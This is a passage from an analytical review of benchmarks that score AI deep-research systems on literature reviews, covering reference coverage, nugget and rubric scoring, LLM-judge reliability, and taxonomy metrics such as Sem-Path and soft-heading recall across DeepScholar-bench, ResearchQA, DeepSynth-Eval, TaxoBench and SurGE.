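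The public ranking, Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), is older still. The Stanford group behind the benchmark updated it on 28 August 2025, and it lists six systems, none newer than mid-2025, so it adds no information about current models. Its scores also differ from the paper's. It gives OpenAI's system a coverage of 0.228 instead of 0.187 and a document importance of 0.176 instead of 0.124. The relevance rates are identical to three decimal places for all six systems, so the group probably rescored the same reports with a changed answer key or different citation data. The order of the systems on coverage barely changes, but the size of the shift shows how much the absolute scores depend on the key.

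### How well the judge identifies core references

Reference coverage is a reliable measure only if the labels that separate core references from the rest are accurate. To check these labels, Patel and colleagues recruited 11 doctoral students in computer science from four North American universities. Each student chose a paper whose related-work section they felt comfortable judging, then named at least six references that any good version of the section should include and at least six that the authors could have omitted or replaced. The LLM judge labelled the same references without access to the students' answers.

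The published result is a confusion matrix, which counts how often each human label coincided with each of the judge's labels across more than 130 references. The following figures come from that table.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| References on which the judge and the humans agree | 65.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | about 0.32 |
| References labelled important by the judge that humans also call important | about 72% |
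| References called important by humans that the judge also labels important | about half |

Agreement of 65.9% sounds better than it is. The students supplied roughly equal numbers of important and unimportant references, so a judge that labelled at random would agree with them about half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.659 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The judge's level of agreement is therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect. SurGE's annotators agreed with each other far more closely, though deciding whether a survey is usable may be an easier task.

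The judge rejected about half of the references that the students considered important, but accepted only about a fifth of those they considered dispensable. Patel and colleagues' wording obscures this difference because they don't use "false negative rate" in its normal sense. Here, the term would normally mean the share of important references that the judge labels unimportant, which is about half according to their matrix.

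The same paper also reports 82% human agreement with the judge on reference importance, as did an earlier version. That figure cannot come from this matrix. It may come from an older set of labels. If so, the lower figure is the one to use because its underlying counts are public.

Even 65.9% may be too high. Students had to name six clear cases of each kind, so they probably skipped the references they were unsure about, which are the ones a judge and an expert would be most likely to disagree on. The sample also covers only computer science, whereas the November set includes economics and biology.

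These rates are also hard to apply to the benchmark itself. A human section in the June set has 23 references on average, of which about 14 or 15 are on arXiv, and the judge labelled 11.47 of those as core. In the validation, it accepted only about half of the references that humans considered important. At that rate it would have accepted seven or eight per paper, even if every arXiv reference were important. The judge must have applied a considerably looser standard to the benchmark's papers than to the students' papers, and its accuracy on the benchmark's papers is unknown.

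This generosity also limits what the repair achieves. If about three-quarters of the authors' arXiv references count as core, reference coverage is close to ordinary recall over the arXiv part of the bibliography. A coverage of 0.187 shows that OpenAI's system of mid-2025 cited few of the papers the authors cited, but not that it missed four-fifths of the works that no competent writer could leave out.

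Comparisons between systems are more reliable, because all of them are scored against the same imperfect key. Patel and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other language models as judges, and the coverage scores from different judges had correlations of at least 0.97 across five systems. The systems' scores also changed little relative to one another when a two-sentence summary or a single research question replaced the abstract, with correlations above 0.95. However, high correlations are easy to obtain when the five systems differ so much in strength, and judges that agree with one another may share the same mistakes.

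### Giving credit for substitutes

A reference is core if no other paper could replace it. DeepScholar-bench removes replaceable references from the answer key, so a system that cites a suitable substitute gains nothing in coverage. *RWGBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for related-work sections, keeps the authors' full list and gives partial credit for substitutes. A program compares the title and abstract of each paper the system cites with those of the papers the authors cited, and estimates how compatible their topics are. *RWGBench* reports the resulting "soft citation recall" alongside the ordinary comparison with the authors' list.

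Giving partial credit for citing a similar paper works well when references are interchangeable. It also avoids a sharp division between core and dispensable references, which the LLM judge and the students often drew in different places. But two papers on similar topics are not necessarily interchangeable. A recent paper that applies a method may closely resemble the one that introduced it, so a system that cites only the recent paper would receive partial credit for the original. DeepScholar-bench would count the original as missed, with no partial credit, if its judge had recognised it as a core reference.

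## Covering the content: facts and checklists

If a benchmark only matches references, a system gets no credit for making an expert's point with a different source. Several benchmarks therefore break the content of the expert text into small items and use an LLM judge to check whether the system's report covers each one.

The best published scores on these tests range from under 40% to just over 75%, but the percentages are not comparable because the benchmarks create and score their items so differently. A high score also doesn't always mean that a system read the literature. On the largest of these tests, a language model that did no searching scored within seven percentage points of the best research product.

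### From a passage to a nugget or a rubric item

One ResearchQA question comes from *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 survey of how language models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. The question is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its reasoning about numbers.

A nugget is a single essential fact. One from this part of the survey might be "models reason better about numbers that were common in their training data", although this example is only an illustration, because ResearchQA uses rubrics instead of nuggets. A report covers the nugget if it states the fact anywhere, regardless of which paper it cites.

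A rubric item is a question about the answer. Yifei and colleagues show three of the items for this question. One is whether the answer discusses the correlation between term frequency and numerical reasoning, which is close to the nugget above. Another is whether the answer refers to the "performance gap" in a 2022 paper by Razeghi and colleagues. In the published example, the system stated that frequency has a significant influence but cited a different paper, and the judge gave it 0 out of 4 on that item. Items like this make a test of content partly a test of reference matching.

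### How DeepScholar-bench scores nuggets

For DeepScholar-bench, Patel and colleagues have a language model extract the essential facts ("nuggets") from each human-written related-work section and label each one "vital" or "okay". GPT-4.1 then judges whether the AI system's report supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

$$\text{nugget coverage} = \frac{\text{nuggets that the report fully supports}}{\text{all nuggets from the human section}}$$

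Patel and colleagues call the published figure the "strict all" score. In the method they follow, "strict" means that partial support gets no credit, and "all" means that "okay" nuggets count as much as "vital" ones. If a section has 15 nuggets and a report supports 6 fully and 3 partly, the report's coverage is 6/15, or 40%.

| System (mid-2025) | Nugget coverage, June set | Nugget coverage, November set |
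|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 0.392 | |
| DeepScholar-ref, GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.384 | 0.479 |
| Search agent, o3 | 0.348 | 0.480 |
| Search agent, Claude Opus 4 | 0.307 | |
| OpenScholar, Llama 4 Scout | 0.278 | |
| Search agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.277 | |
| Search agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.265 | |
| DeepScholar-ref, Llama 4 Scout | 0.241 | 0.358 |
| Search agent, Llama 4 Scout | 0.193 | 0.252 |

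OpenAI's system had the best score in the main experiment, 0.392, meaning it covered about two in five of the facts in the human sections. It also wrote the longest reports of any system, averaging 864 words against 497 for the human sections, and the measure has no penalty for length.

Nugget coverage and reference coverage can move in opposite directions. All four configurations that Patel and colleagues ran on both sets covered more nuggets on the November set but found a smaller share of the core references there. OpenScholar scored almost zero on every retrieval measure in June, probably because its sources lacked arXiv links, but it covered as many nuggets as the Gemini search agent. The nugget score depends only on the text, so missing links don't affect it.

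The nugget score also doesn't measure the quality of citations. Patel and colleagues print five systems' reports for TaxAgent, the paper on designing fiscal policy, all written with Llama 4 Scout. All five reports state that an established model of optimal taxation fails to account for differences between taxpayers and for irrational behaviour. Their wording is so similar that the systems probably took the point from the paper's abstract, which was in their prompt. But their citations for it have little in common. One system cites a paper on property taxation, and another cites a paper on how international taxation affects businesses in Georgia. If this point were among the nuggets, all five reports would get full credit for it, even though it probably came from the prompt and some of the sources look unsuitable.

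Some of the other nuggets may be very hard to guess. Researchers writing a related-work section usually also argue that their own paper fills a gap, so they choose facts about earlier work that support that argument. A system that has only the abstract has to guess which facts they chose. Part of the missing 60% may therefore be content that a different expert would also have left out.

### What the human checks of nuggets cover

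Patel and colleagues report 83.33% agreement between human annotators and the language model on the importance of nuggets, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the coverage scores. The annotators labeled each nugget as vital, okay or irrelevant for understanding the paper. They found none irrelevant, which is good evidence that the model extracts sensible facts. But the "strict all" score treats vital and okay nuggets alike, so agreement about which are vital has little bearing on it.

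A more relevant figure, from a table in the appendix, is that humans and the judge agreed 70% of the time on whether a report covered a nugget fully, partly or not at all. The same table gives 72% for agreement on importance, and the paper does not explain why this differs from 83.33%.

The 83.33% may also come from a very small sample. The appendix mentions over 300 human annotations across all the tasks, more than 130 of them about references, but gives no separate count for nuggets. Every percentage in the published matrix (58.33%, 25%, 8.33% and 8.33%) is a multiple of one-twelfth, which is consistent with a sample of 12 nuggets and agreement on 10. If that was the sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 55% and 95%.

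The choice of judge affects nugget scores more than reference scores, for which the correlations between judges were at least 0.97. Nugget scores from GPT-4o and Llama 4 had a correlation of only 0.41 across the same five systems, while those from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model had a correlation of 0.92. Five systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but small differences in nugget coverage, such as 0.392 against 0.384, are too unreliable to rank systems by.

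### How ResearchQA turns surveys into checklists

ResearchQA is far larger, with 21,400 questions and 160,000 rubric items. Yifei and colleagues searched the 20 most-cited publication venues in each research field listed by Google Scholar for titles with words such as "survey" or "literature review". They then used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to discard papers that were not literature reviews, which left about 54,000 surveys.

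They then removed introductions, very short sections and sections with fewer than three citations from the surveys, and used about 319,000 of the remaining sections. GPT-4.1 mini summarised each section and wrote a question with a reference answer, drawing on at least three sentences of the original.

The most important filter removed questions whose valid answers could vary too much, because a checklist is fair only if different experts would want roughly the same things in the answer. GPT-4.1 mini rated this variability from 1 to 10 for each question, and Yifei and colleagues removed every question that scored above 4. They also removed questions that scored below 7 for making sense on their own, such as those that refer to "this study". Fewer than one question remained for every ten sections used.

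This filter makes marking more reliable, but it removes questions on which experts are likely to disagree. Those are often the questions for which a researcher most needs a survey, and without them the benchmark can't measure how well a system handles disagreement. The filter also relies on a language model to predict how much experts would differ. The filter's effect looks modest, since human experts classed 93% of the benchmark's questions as closed or only partly open, compared with 87% of questions that the model wrote from survey titles alone.

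### Where the rubric items come from

GPT-4.1 mini wrote two rubrics for each question, one based on the question and the reference answer from the survey, the other based only on the question and the model's training. Both included items about specific information, items about depth of explanation and items about citing a particular paper.

Yifei and colleagues then merged the two rubrics into a "hybrid". They used the model to remove duplicates and rank the items by importance, dropped items about papers they could not find on Google Scholar, and kept the top eight. About 39% of the items do not come from the survey and therefore rest on a language model's judgment of what a good answer should contain.

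Yifei and colleagues recruited doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher to check the questions and rubrics, and 31 of them finished the task. These participants judged 96% of the questions at least slightly likely to reflect what researchers want to know, though they rarely chose "very likely". For all three kinds of rubric, they thought 84% to 86% of the items deserved at least a sentence in the answer.

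That last result suggests that surveys add less to the benchmark than one would expect, since experts found the items a model wrote from memory about as worthwhile as the items from surveys. Surveys do provide some protection against errors. The experts marked 11% of the memory-only items as empty, unclear or wrong, the highest rate of the three, and noted that some referred to papers that do not exist. They were also more likely to say that leaving out an item would seriously harm the answer if the item came from a hybrid rubric.

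The experts' fields limit what these checks show. Fifteen worked on natural language processing and six on computer vision. Four were in biomedicine, although the largest group of questions, about 7,500, is in health and medicine. The only annotators from the humanities were three linguists. The checks are good evidence for questions about AI but much weaker evidence for questions in most of the 75 fields.

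### High coverage without a search

Yifei and colleagues tested 18 systems from mid-2025 or earlier, asking each for an answer of about 250 words with citations. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the answers, marking each rubric item from 0 (not at all covered) to 4 (completely covered). The coverage score is the average mark as a percentage of 4.

Perplexity's deep research product, sonar-deep-research, came first with 75.29%. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research came second with 72.69%, but it answered only about a fifth of the questions because each answer cost about $1.15. The scores of three general language models show how much of this performance is possible without specialised research tools.

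| Language model | No search | Passages from retrieved papers | Provider's own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 59.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4% | 64.8% | |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.3% | 62.5% | 69.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.8% from memory, only 6.5 points below the best product. Giving the models passages from academic papers lowered all three models' coverage, and Gemini lost almost nine points. One likely reason is that models required to base their answers on 20 short passages cover what is in them instead of giving a general account of the topic. A general account suits these rubrics well because survey articles mostly contain established knowledge, which other texts in a model's training data will often repeat.

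The items that GPT-4.1 mini wrote from memory may strengthen this effect. They list what one language model would include in an answer, and other language models would probably include similar things. Separate scores for the two kinds of item would show how large the effect is, but Yifei and colleagues do not publish them.

Rubric coverage measures reasonably well whether an answer contains the expected content, but poorly how well a system finds literature. A reader who wants to know whether a system can do a literature review should also use a test of citations.

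Scores also vary by subject. Averaged over all 18 systems, coverage was 3.2 points higher in the physical sciences than in health and 4.8 points higher than in the humanities. The humanities were among the two weakest areas for every system. These differences are smaller than those between many of the systems, but benchmarks that draw only on computer science would not show them.

### What the best system left out

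Yifei and colleagues sorted the rubric items into types by looking for characteristic words and counted how often Perplexity's system fully covered an item. The last column below is 100% minus the error rate in their paper.

| Type of item | Share of all items | Completely covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a particular paper | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| Mentions a limitation | 2.7% | 47.6% |
| Makes a comparison | 14.2% | 48.1% |
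| Gives an example | 11.2% | 53.2% |
| Describes a cause or effect | 15.5% | 53.7% |
| Other | 48.1% | 56.4% |

Weighting the last column by the shares shows that the system with 75% coverage completely covered only about half of the items and averaged about 2 out of 4 on the rest. DeepScholar-bench would give no credit for partly covered items, so this difference in marking alone could reduce a score of 75% to about 50%. The judge also gave full marks about twice as often as human experts did on a shared sample.

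Citation items stand out because answers completely cover fewer than 11% of them. This is probably partly because an item names one paper when several might do, as in the numerical reasoning example. A 250-word answer also has room for only a few citations. These items make up so little of the rubric that a system could fail all of them and still score over 90%, so ResearchQA's headline figure gives very little weight to whether an answer cites the papers experts would expect.

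### DeepSynth-Eval: writing from supplied papers

When a DeepScholar-bench report lacks a fact, the system may have failed to find the paper or failed to use it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TaxoBench, separated these possibilities in *DeepSynth-Eval* by supplying the source material. Each of their 96 tasks comes from a published survey, usually in computer science. The system receives material from the works that survey cites and has to write a survey based on it.

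The checklists are much longer than ResearchQA's, with about 200 items per task. A language model divided each survey into topics and drafted items for each topic, because it tended to miss or invent facts when it worked on the whole survey at once. Six computer scientists then reviewed the 322 candidate tasks in two rounds and kept 96.

On average, 128 of the items for a task are "general" items about facts. For a survey of reasoning in language models, one item is that the report describes Tree-of-Thought, a prompting method, as having a tree-like structure. The other 72 or so are "constraint" items about organisation. The same survey sorts methods for efficient reasoning into three groups, but another author could reasonably sort them differently, so Zhang and colleagues put the three groups in the prompt and check whether the report describes the right methods under each. This is fairer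 than expecting a system to guess an author's arrangement, but it means the test measures how well a system fills in a given structure, not whether it can devise one.

The marking differs from the other suites because errors cost something. The judge gives an item 1 if the report covers it correctly, 0 if the report omits it and −1 if the report gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues group related items and give full marks for a group once the total reaches a threshold:

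$$\text{group score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{threshold}}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a group lists 15 representative methods and the threshold is 10. A report with 9 correct, 2 wrong and 4 missing gets (9 − 2)/10, or 70%. A report with 12 correct and 2 wrong gets full marks, because 12 − 2 reaches the threshold. The overall score is the unweighted average across groups. A good survey doesn't have to mention every method, and the threshold allows for that, but it also lets a report with enough correct items contain errors without losing marks.

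### Results when the papers are supplied

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing a survey. In the first, the model read a short summary of every paper and wrote all of it in one pass. In the second, the model planned the survey, chose papers for each section, read their full texts, wrote the sections one by one and edited the result. All the models date from 2025. Precision in this table is the share of items mentioned in the report that were correct.

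| Language model | Score, one pass | Score, in stages | Precision, one pass | Precision, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 17.3% | 69.5% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 79.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8% | 35.5% | 79.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 33.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% |

Most of the lost marks came from omissions. In one pass, GPT-5.2 covered 26.0% of the items correctly, got 4.4% wrong and did not mention the other 69.6%. The model had material from all the papers, so it did not omit these items because it failed to find the papers. It may still have lacked some of the facts, because a short summary leaves out many details that a survey's tables include.

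Working in stages raised every model's overall score and precision. Zhang and colleagues credit the planning, but the staged method also let the model read full papers, so the better results could come mainly from the additional text.

Zhang and colleagues also claim in their abstract that staged writing improves adherence to complex instructions about structure, but their results support this only for the two Qwen models. On constraint items, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27.0% with or without staged writing, and GPT-5.2 fell from 36.1% to 26.2% with it. Part of GPT-5.2's problem was the final editing step, in which it often replaced whole sections with notes such as "Content unchanged from draft". When the reports with these notes are excluded, its overall score on the remaining 59 tasks was 37.0%, the highest of any system in the paper, but its constraint score was still only 28.4%.

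Zhang and colleagues tested the judge by having it mark the original surveys, which scored 96.1%. This shows that the judge recognises the items when they are present. But the items came from those surveys, so the score isn't evidence that anyone else could reach 96%. A second expert writing from the same papers would certainly score lower, and nobody has measured by how much, which makes it hard to say how bad 37% is.

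In the January 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues also tested complete deep research products on 39 of the tasks. They gave the products the web addresses of the surveys' references and told them to use no other sources. OpenAI's product scored 28.7% and Doubao's 26.4%, no better than the stronger models in the controlled test. The products often cited only some of the papers on the list. They had to open the pages themselves and follow a long set of restrictions, so their scores partly reflect how well they could access the papers and follow the unusual instructions.

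### Why the percentages differ so much

| Benchmark | Source of the items | Partly covered item | Wrong statement | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScholar-bench | Related-work section | No credit | No penalty | 39.2% (June set), 48.0% (November set) |
| ResearchQA | About 61% survey, 39% language model | Partial credit | No penalty | 75.3% |
| DeepSynth-Eval | Survey article | No separate mark | Loses a mark | 35.5% (all tasks), 37.0% (59 tasks) |

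Scores depend as much on the size of the task as on the marking. ResearchQA has at most eight items for a question about one section of a survey. DeepSynth-Eval has about 200 for the whole survey, many of them details such as the values in a table. A system could be equally capable at both tasks and still score much lower on DeepSynth-Eval. None of the three scores measures the share of a field's important knowledge that a system can report, because each depends on how finely the benchmark divides the expert text.

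### Questions and rubrics that experts wrote for the test

Specialists wrote ScholarQABench's questions for the test, so it has no source survey. The writers of its long answers all had over three years' experience and relevant publications. The abstract's total of 208 long answers appears to include the 100 questions that have only a rubric. Asai and colleagues score systems automatically on whether answers are correct, cover the expected content and cite their sources accurately.

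In the 2024 results, a small version of OpenScholar scored 5% higher than GPT-4o on correctness and, according to the abstract, 7% higher than PaperQA2, another system for scientific questions. Adding OpenScholar's search and revision steps to GPT-4o improved its correctness by 12%. On its own, GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time. The models tested are now two years old, and a model without a search tool is especially likely to make up references.

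OpenScholar did much worse on ResearchQA. The same small version covered 54.7% of the rubric items, the second-lowest score of the 18 systems, although its answers were about twice the requested length. GPT-4o with web search covered 66.0%. The two benchmarks' results are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o had no search in the earlier result and the questions are different. Still, they show that a system's standing can change greatly with the checklist, even when both tests are about synthesising scientific literature.

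The main advantage of a purpose-written key is that an expert can decide what matters for the question. The writer of a survey never saw the question and had other aims, such as covering a field evenly or explaining a new classification. In ResearchQA and DeepSynth-Eval, a language model has to infer from the survey what a good answer would need. It may treat a passing detail as essential, and the survey's writer has no chance to correct the mistake.

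An answer key written specifically for a benchmark can also cover a question that no survey has addressed. The answer to a question taken from a survey is already assembled in that survey, which probably makes the question easier for a system that finds or remembers the text.

The disadvantage is that each expert answer takes about an hour. At that rate, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to answer ResearchQA's 21,400 questions. ScholarQABench has only 100 rubrics, so a difference of a few points between two systems may be due to chance, and there are too few questions to compare many subjects.

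The two approaches overlap more than this comparison suggests. Yifei and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini examples from ScholarQABench to show it how to write rubric items, so a small amount of expert work influenced all 160,000 items. Experts could also check a sample of the survey-mined items in each field and remove the trivial ones, which would take far less work than writing new answers. ResearchQA's 31 annotators did some of this in only eight fields, and Yifei and colleagues used their ratings to assess the method, not to correct the items.

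## Organising the field: headings and taxonomies

A survey names the important papers, reports what they found, groups them by approach and contrasts the groups, so that a newcomer can see the main options and where they conflict. A reference list doesn't show this organisation, so citation recall and precision can't measure it. Two reports that cite the same 50 papers would get the same scores even if one listed them by publication date and the other sorted them into three rival methods.

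TaxoBench, SurGE and DeepScholar-bench all score organisation, with very different results. The best systems beat the human authors on DeepScholar-bench, but on TaxoBench's main measure they score barely higher than a tree with no organisation. Much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks measure organisation.

### How TaxoBench uses expert-drawn trees

TaxoBench takes its answer key from the diagrams in which survey authors divide their field into branches and sub-branches. It started from over 200 surveys and kept 72 highly cited ones (354.5 citations on average) that had such a diagram. Annotators then read the cited papers and assigned 3,815 of them to the diagrams' categories. The average diagram has 53 papers in 14 categories and is 4.86 levels deep. Nobody measured how often two annotators would put the same paper in the same category, which TaxoBench calls the most important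 gap in its validation.

The benchmark has two modes. In "Deep Research" mode, a system receives only the topic, so it has to find the papers and build its own tree. In "Bottom-Up" mode, it receives the expert's papers and only has to organise them.

The best of seven deep research products, OpenAI's with o3, found 20.92% of the papers the experts cited, but it averaged 17.8% over three repeated runs. In a later test of three newer products, the share found reached 25.1%, mainly because they listed more papers. The o3 product had only about 11 of an expert's 53 papers to organise, so the Bottom-Up results are much more informative about organisation.

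### Comparing the path to each paper

Every paper in a tree has a path of headings leading to it. In one survey of AI agents, the path to the Tree of Thoughts paper runs from the survey's topic to "Planning Capability of LLM-based Agents" and then to "In-Context Learning Methods". TaxoBench's Sem-Path measure compares this path with the path to the same paper in the system's tree.

A program matches the headings of the two paths in order. Each matched pair costs between 0 (same meaning) and 1 (unrelated), and each heading left over in the longer path costs 1. If the total cost for paper $d$ is $J_d$ and $D$ is the set of papers in both trees, the score is

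$$\text{Sem-Path} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{1 + J_d}$$

Suppose a system puts the Tree of Thoughts paper under "Reasoning and planning", directly below the topic. The matching topic adds 0 to the total, the difference between the two planning headings might add 0.3, and the leftover heading adds 1. The total is 1.3, so the paper's score is 1/(1 + 1.3), or 43%. Even if the planning headings had matched perfectly, the missing level would have limited the score to 50%.

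### Scores close to no organisation at all

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, mostly from 2026, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. All 16 configurations scored between 28% and 30%. To interpret these results, they also scored some deliberately bad trees.

| Tree | Sem-Path |
|---|---|
| A separate category for every paper | 26.0% |
| All papers in one category | 27.5% |
| 16 model configurations | 28.1% to 30.0% |
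| Expert's tree with the papers shuffled at random | 49.5% |
| Two human annotators (10 surveys only) | 53.9% |
| Expert's own tree | 100% |

The models' trees are better than the table suggests, because they do group related papers and Sem-Path barely reflects this. TaxoBench also uses the adjusted Rand index, which checks for every pair of papers whether both trees keep them together or apart. Random grouping would score about 0, and the models scored 22% to 35%.

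The shuffled tree shows the opposite problem. Its papers are placed randomly, yet it scores almost as high as the human annotators because it has the expert's headings and number of levels. Sem-Path therefore depends much more on a tree's wording and depth than on whether the papers are in the right categories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting a version that adjusts for depth.

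The models built trees of only 3 to 4 levels, while the experts' trees averaged 4.86. The models' prompt included a three-level example, which might have encouraged this, but replacing it with a five-level example added less than one level in the four older models tested. Explicitly asking for about five levels worked better. GPT-5 then matched the experts' average depth, but two-thirds of its categories contained a single paper and its adjusted Rand index fell from 29% to 15%.

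The adjusted version of Sem-Path collapses the expert's tree to the depth of the system's tree before comparing them. The models then score 32% to 42%. On the ten surveys that people also organised, the humans average 54.1% and Kimi K3, the model with the best adjusted Rand index on those surveys, averages 40.8%. The humans scored higher on all ten. This is TaxoBench's best evidence that human trees are closer to the experts' than the models' are. The adjusted score mostly reflects the choice of headings, since a tree with the expert's headings and randomly placed papers scores 77.3%.

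### Why 100% is the wrong ceiling

The two annotators were computer science graduate students who had not written the surveys and who worked from the same titles and abstracts as the models. Their trees had Sem-Path scores of 53.9% against the expert's and 50.6% against each other's, so competent people can organise the same papers in ways that are only about half alike by this measure. A system that scored 54% would agree with the expert about as well as these annotators did. To score 100%, it would have to reproduce one author's headings, though a survey with different headings can also be good.

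These figures come from a small human study that changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Can Deep Research Agents Retrieve and Organize?*, reported 47% to 58% for three independent groups of annotators and 28% to 29% for 12 models. The latest version has two annotators and excludes a third submission that failed a check for independent work.

Zhang and colleagues print one human-made tree as an example. It has the same seven groups of papers as the expert's tree, in the same order, and differs only in its headings, such as "Tool Utilization" instead of "Tool Employment". Both trees put a survey of knowledge graph embeddings by itself under long-term memory. Someone who had never seen the expert's tree would be unlikely to match it this closely by chance, although a list of papers in the expert's order could have suggested the groups. The independence checks compared annotators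 with one another, not with the expert, so they would not have detected this similarity. If other human trees are similar, the 54% figure overstates how closely independent specialists agree.

Human agreement looks weaker on the adjusted Rand index. One annotator scored 69.6% against the experts and the other 23.0%, and they scored only 22.9% against each other. The models averaged 35.8% against the experts. These results show that people vary too much for one expert's grouping to be a reliable standard, not that models group papers better than people do.

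### Faults that need no reference tree

A low score can mean that a tree is bad or that it is a reasonable alternative to the expert's. The earlier version of TaxoBench tried to distinguish these cases by also reporting faults that it described as detectable without comparison to an expert's tree. Among 1,000 trees made by models, 75.9% had overlapping categories at the same level, and 83.4% had some branches that were far more developed than others. In 51.2%, the categories failed to be mutually exclusive and together cover the whole topic. Such evidence would be valuable because a survey that discusses the same subject under two headings is confusing however the expert divided the field.

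The latest version withdraws much of this claim. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar check to the experts' trees and found overlapping categories in 80.6% of them, slightly more than in the models' trees. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o judged the models' trees, while the experts' were checked with a measure of similarity in meaning. Still, it suggests that the check mostly detects related headings, which any good survey will have. A similar check also found about 64% of the experts' trees unbalanced, and GPT-4o's instructions for judging balance referred to the expert's tree. No figure is given for the third fault in the experts' trees.

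Zhang and colleagues now sort their findings by how much they depend on the expert's work. Recall requires only the expert's list of papers. Comparisons of depth or the number of categories require only summary figures from the expert's tree, while Sem-Path and the adjusted Rand index require the whole tree. This division is more accurate, but no finding is fully independent of the experts. A tree with three levels, for example, is shallow only compared with the trees survey authors usually draw.

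Some of the simple counts are still useful. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 28.3 categories on average, twice as many as the experts, and 43.5% of them contained a single paper, compared with 17.0% of the experts' categories and 5.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A category with one paper doesn't group anything, so a taxonomy with many of them is a poor guide to a field, however the experts organised theirs.

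### SurGE's two outline scores

SurGE compares the headings of a generated survey with those of the expert-written source survey. For its *structure quality score*, an LLM judge reads both outlines, with heading levels marked, and rates how closely they match in structure, meaning and wording. *Soft-heading recall*, which uses no judge, estimates how much of the source outline the generated headings cover and gives partial credit for similar wording.

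The calculation starts by estimating how many distinct headings a list $A$ contains:

$$S(A) = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \text{sim}(A_i, A_j)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning between two headings. Two unrelated headings count as 2, and two identical ones count as 1. With $P$ for the system's headings and $E$ for the expert's,

$$\text{soft-heading recall} = \frac{S(P) + S(E) - S(P \cup E)}{S(E)}$$

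Suppose the expert has two unrelated headings, "Retrieval" and "Evaluation", and the system has only "Search methods", which has a similarity of 0.8 to "Retrieval" and 0 to "Evaluation". Then $S(E)$ is 2, $S(P)$ is 1, and the combined list counts as 2.11. The recall is (1 + 2 − 2.11)/2, or about 44%, compared with 50% if the system's heading exactly matched one of the expert's.

Zhang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this kind of formula. It ignores the hierarchy, so a system could put every subheading in the wrong chapter without losing credit. It can also give a recall above 100%. For example, if the expert's only heading is "Planning and memory" and the system's headings are "Planning" and "Memory", with similarities of 0.7 to the expert's heading and 0 to each other, recall is about 141%.

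Su and colleagues report both scores for the six systems they tested, none with a model newer than 2025.

| System | Structure quality score | Soft-heading recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.68 | 79.0% |
| Simple pipeline, GPT-4o | 0.76 | 66.6% |
| Simple pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.29 | 75.9% |
| AutoSurvey, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.39 | 97.0% |
| StepSurvey, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.20 | 97.6% |
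| SurveyForge, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.05 | 94.9% |

They conclude that systems need an explicit planning stage to structure a survey well. Soft-heading recall supports this, since the three systems that plan an outline all scored much higher than the simple pipelines. But the formula doesn't directly penalise unnecessary headings, so it may favour systems that write long outlines. The judge's scores support the conclusion less clearly. The simple pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both StepSurvey and SurveyForge, so a stronger model may make up for the lack of a planning stage.

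To check the judge, doctoral researchers ranked four anonymous surveys on each topic by structure, three from AI systems and one the human original. The structure quality score had a Spearman correlation of 0.883 with their rankings (1 would mean the same order every time). But the human survey's outline is also the answer key, so it should get the top score automatically, and the researchers usually ranked it first too. Without the human survey, the correlation was 0.707. This figure is more relevant for comparing AI systems and is reasonably good, but it comes from only three systems, all using the same language model. Su and colleagues report no such check for soft-heading recall.

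### DeepScholar-bench's comparison with the human text

DeepScholar-bench uses GPT-4o to compare an AI system's related-work section with the human-written one and pick the better organised and more coherent of the two. The AI version isn't scored on how closely it matches the human one. Patel and colleagues vary the order of the two texts because LLM judges can favour a text for its position.

On the June 2025 set, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had a win rate of 85.7% against the human sections. This figure includes ties, so the judge may have strictly preferred the system's text less often. DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and o3 had the same score, and the search agent with Llama 4 scored 15.1%.

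A high win rate is weak evidence that a system has understood how the field divides. The judge has no expert tree to compare with, and a well-written text about the wrong papers can win. When DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 used Tavily, a web search service, instead of arXiv's search, its organisation score rose from 69.8% to 92.9%, the highest in the main experiments. Its coverage of the core references fell from 15.2% to 7.0%.

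The human check of this judge also seems to be very small. Patel and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 71.43% of comparisons, or five-sevenths. Every other figure in the published matrix is also a multiple of one-seventh. The judge and the annotators both preferred the AI text in 57.14% of comparisons and the human text in 14.29%. In the remaining 28.57%, the judge called a tie but the annotators had a preference. The check therefore probably used seven comparisons, with agreement on five. A larger multiple of seven is possible but less likely, because every count would then have to share a common factor. With seven comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

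## Are the references an expert chose a sound standard?

Scoring a report by its overlap with an expert's bibliography depends on three premises:

1. The authors of a published review know the literature on their topic.
2. The works they cite are the ones that matter for that topic.
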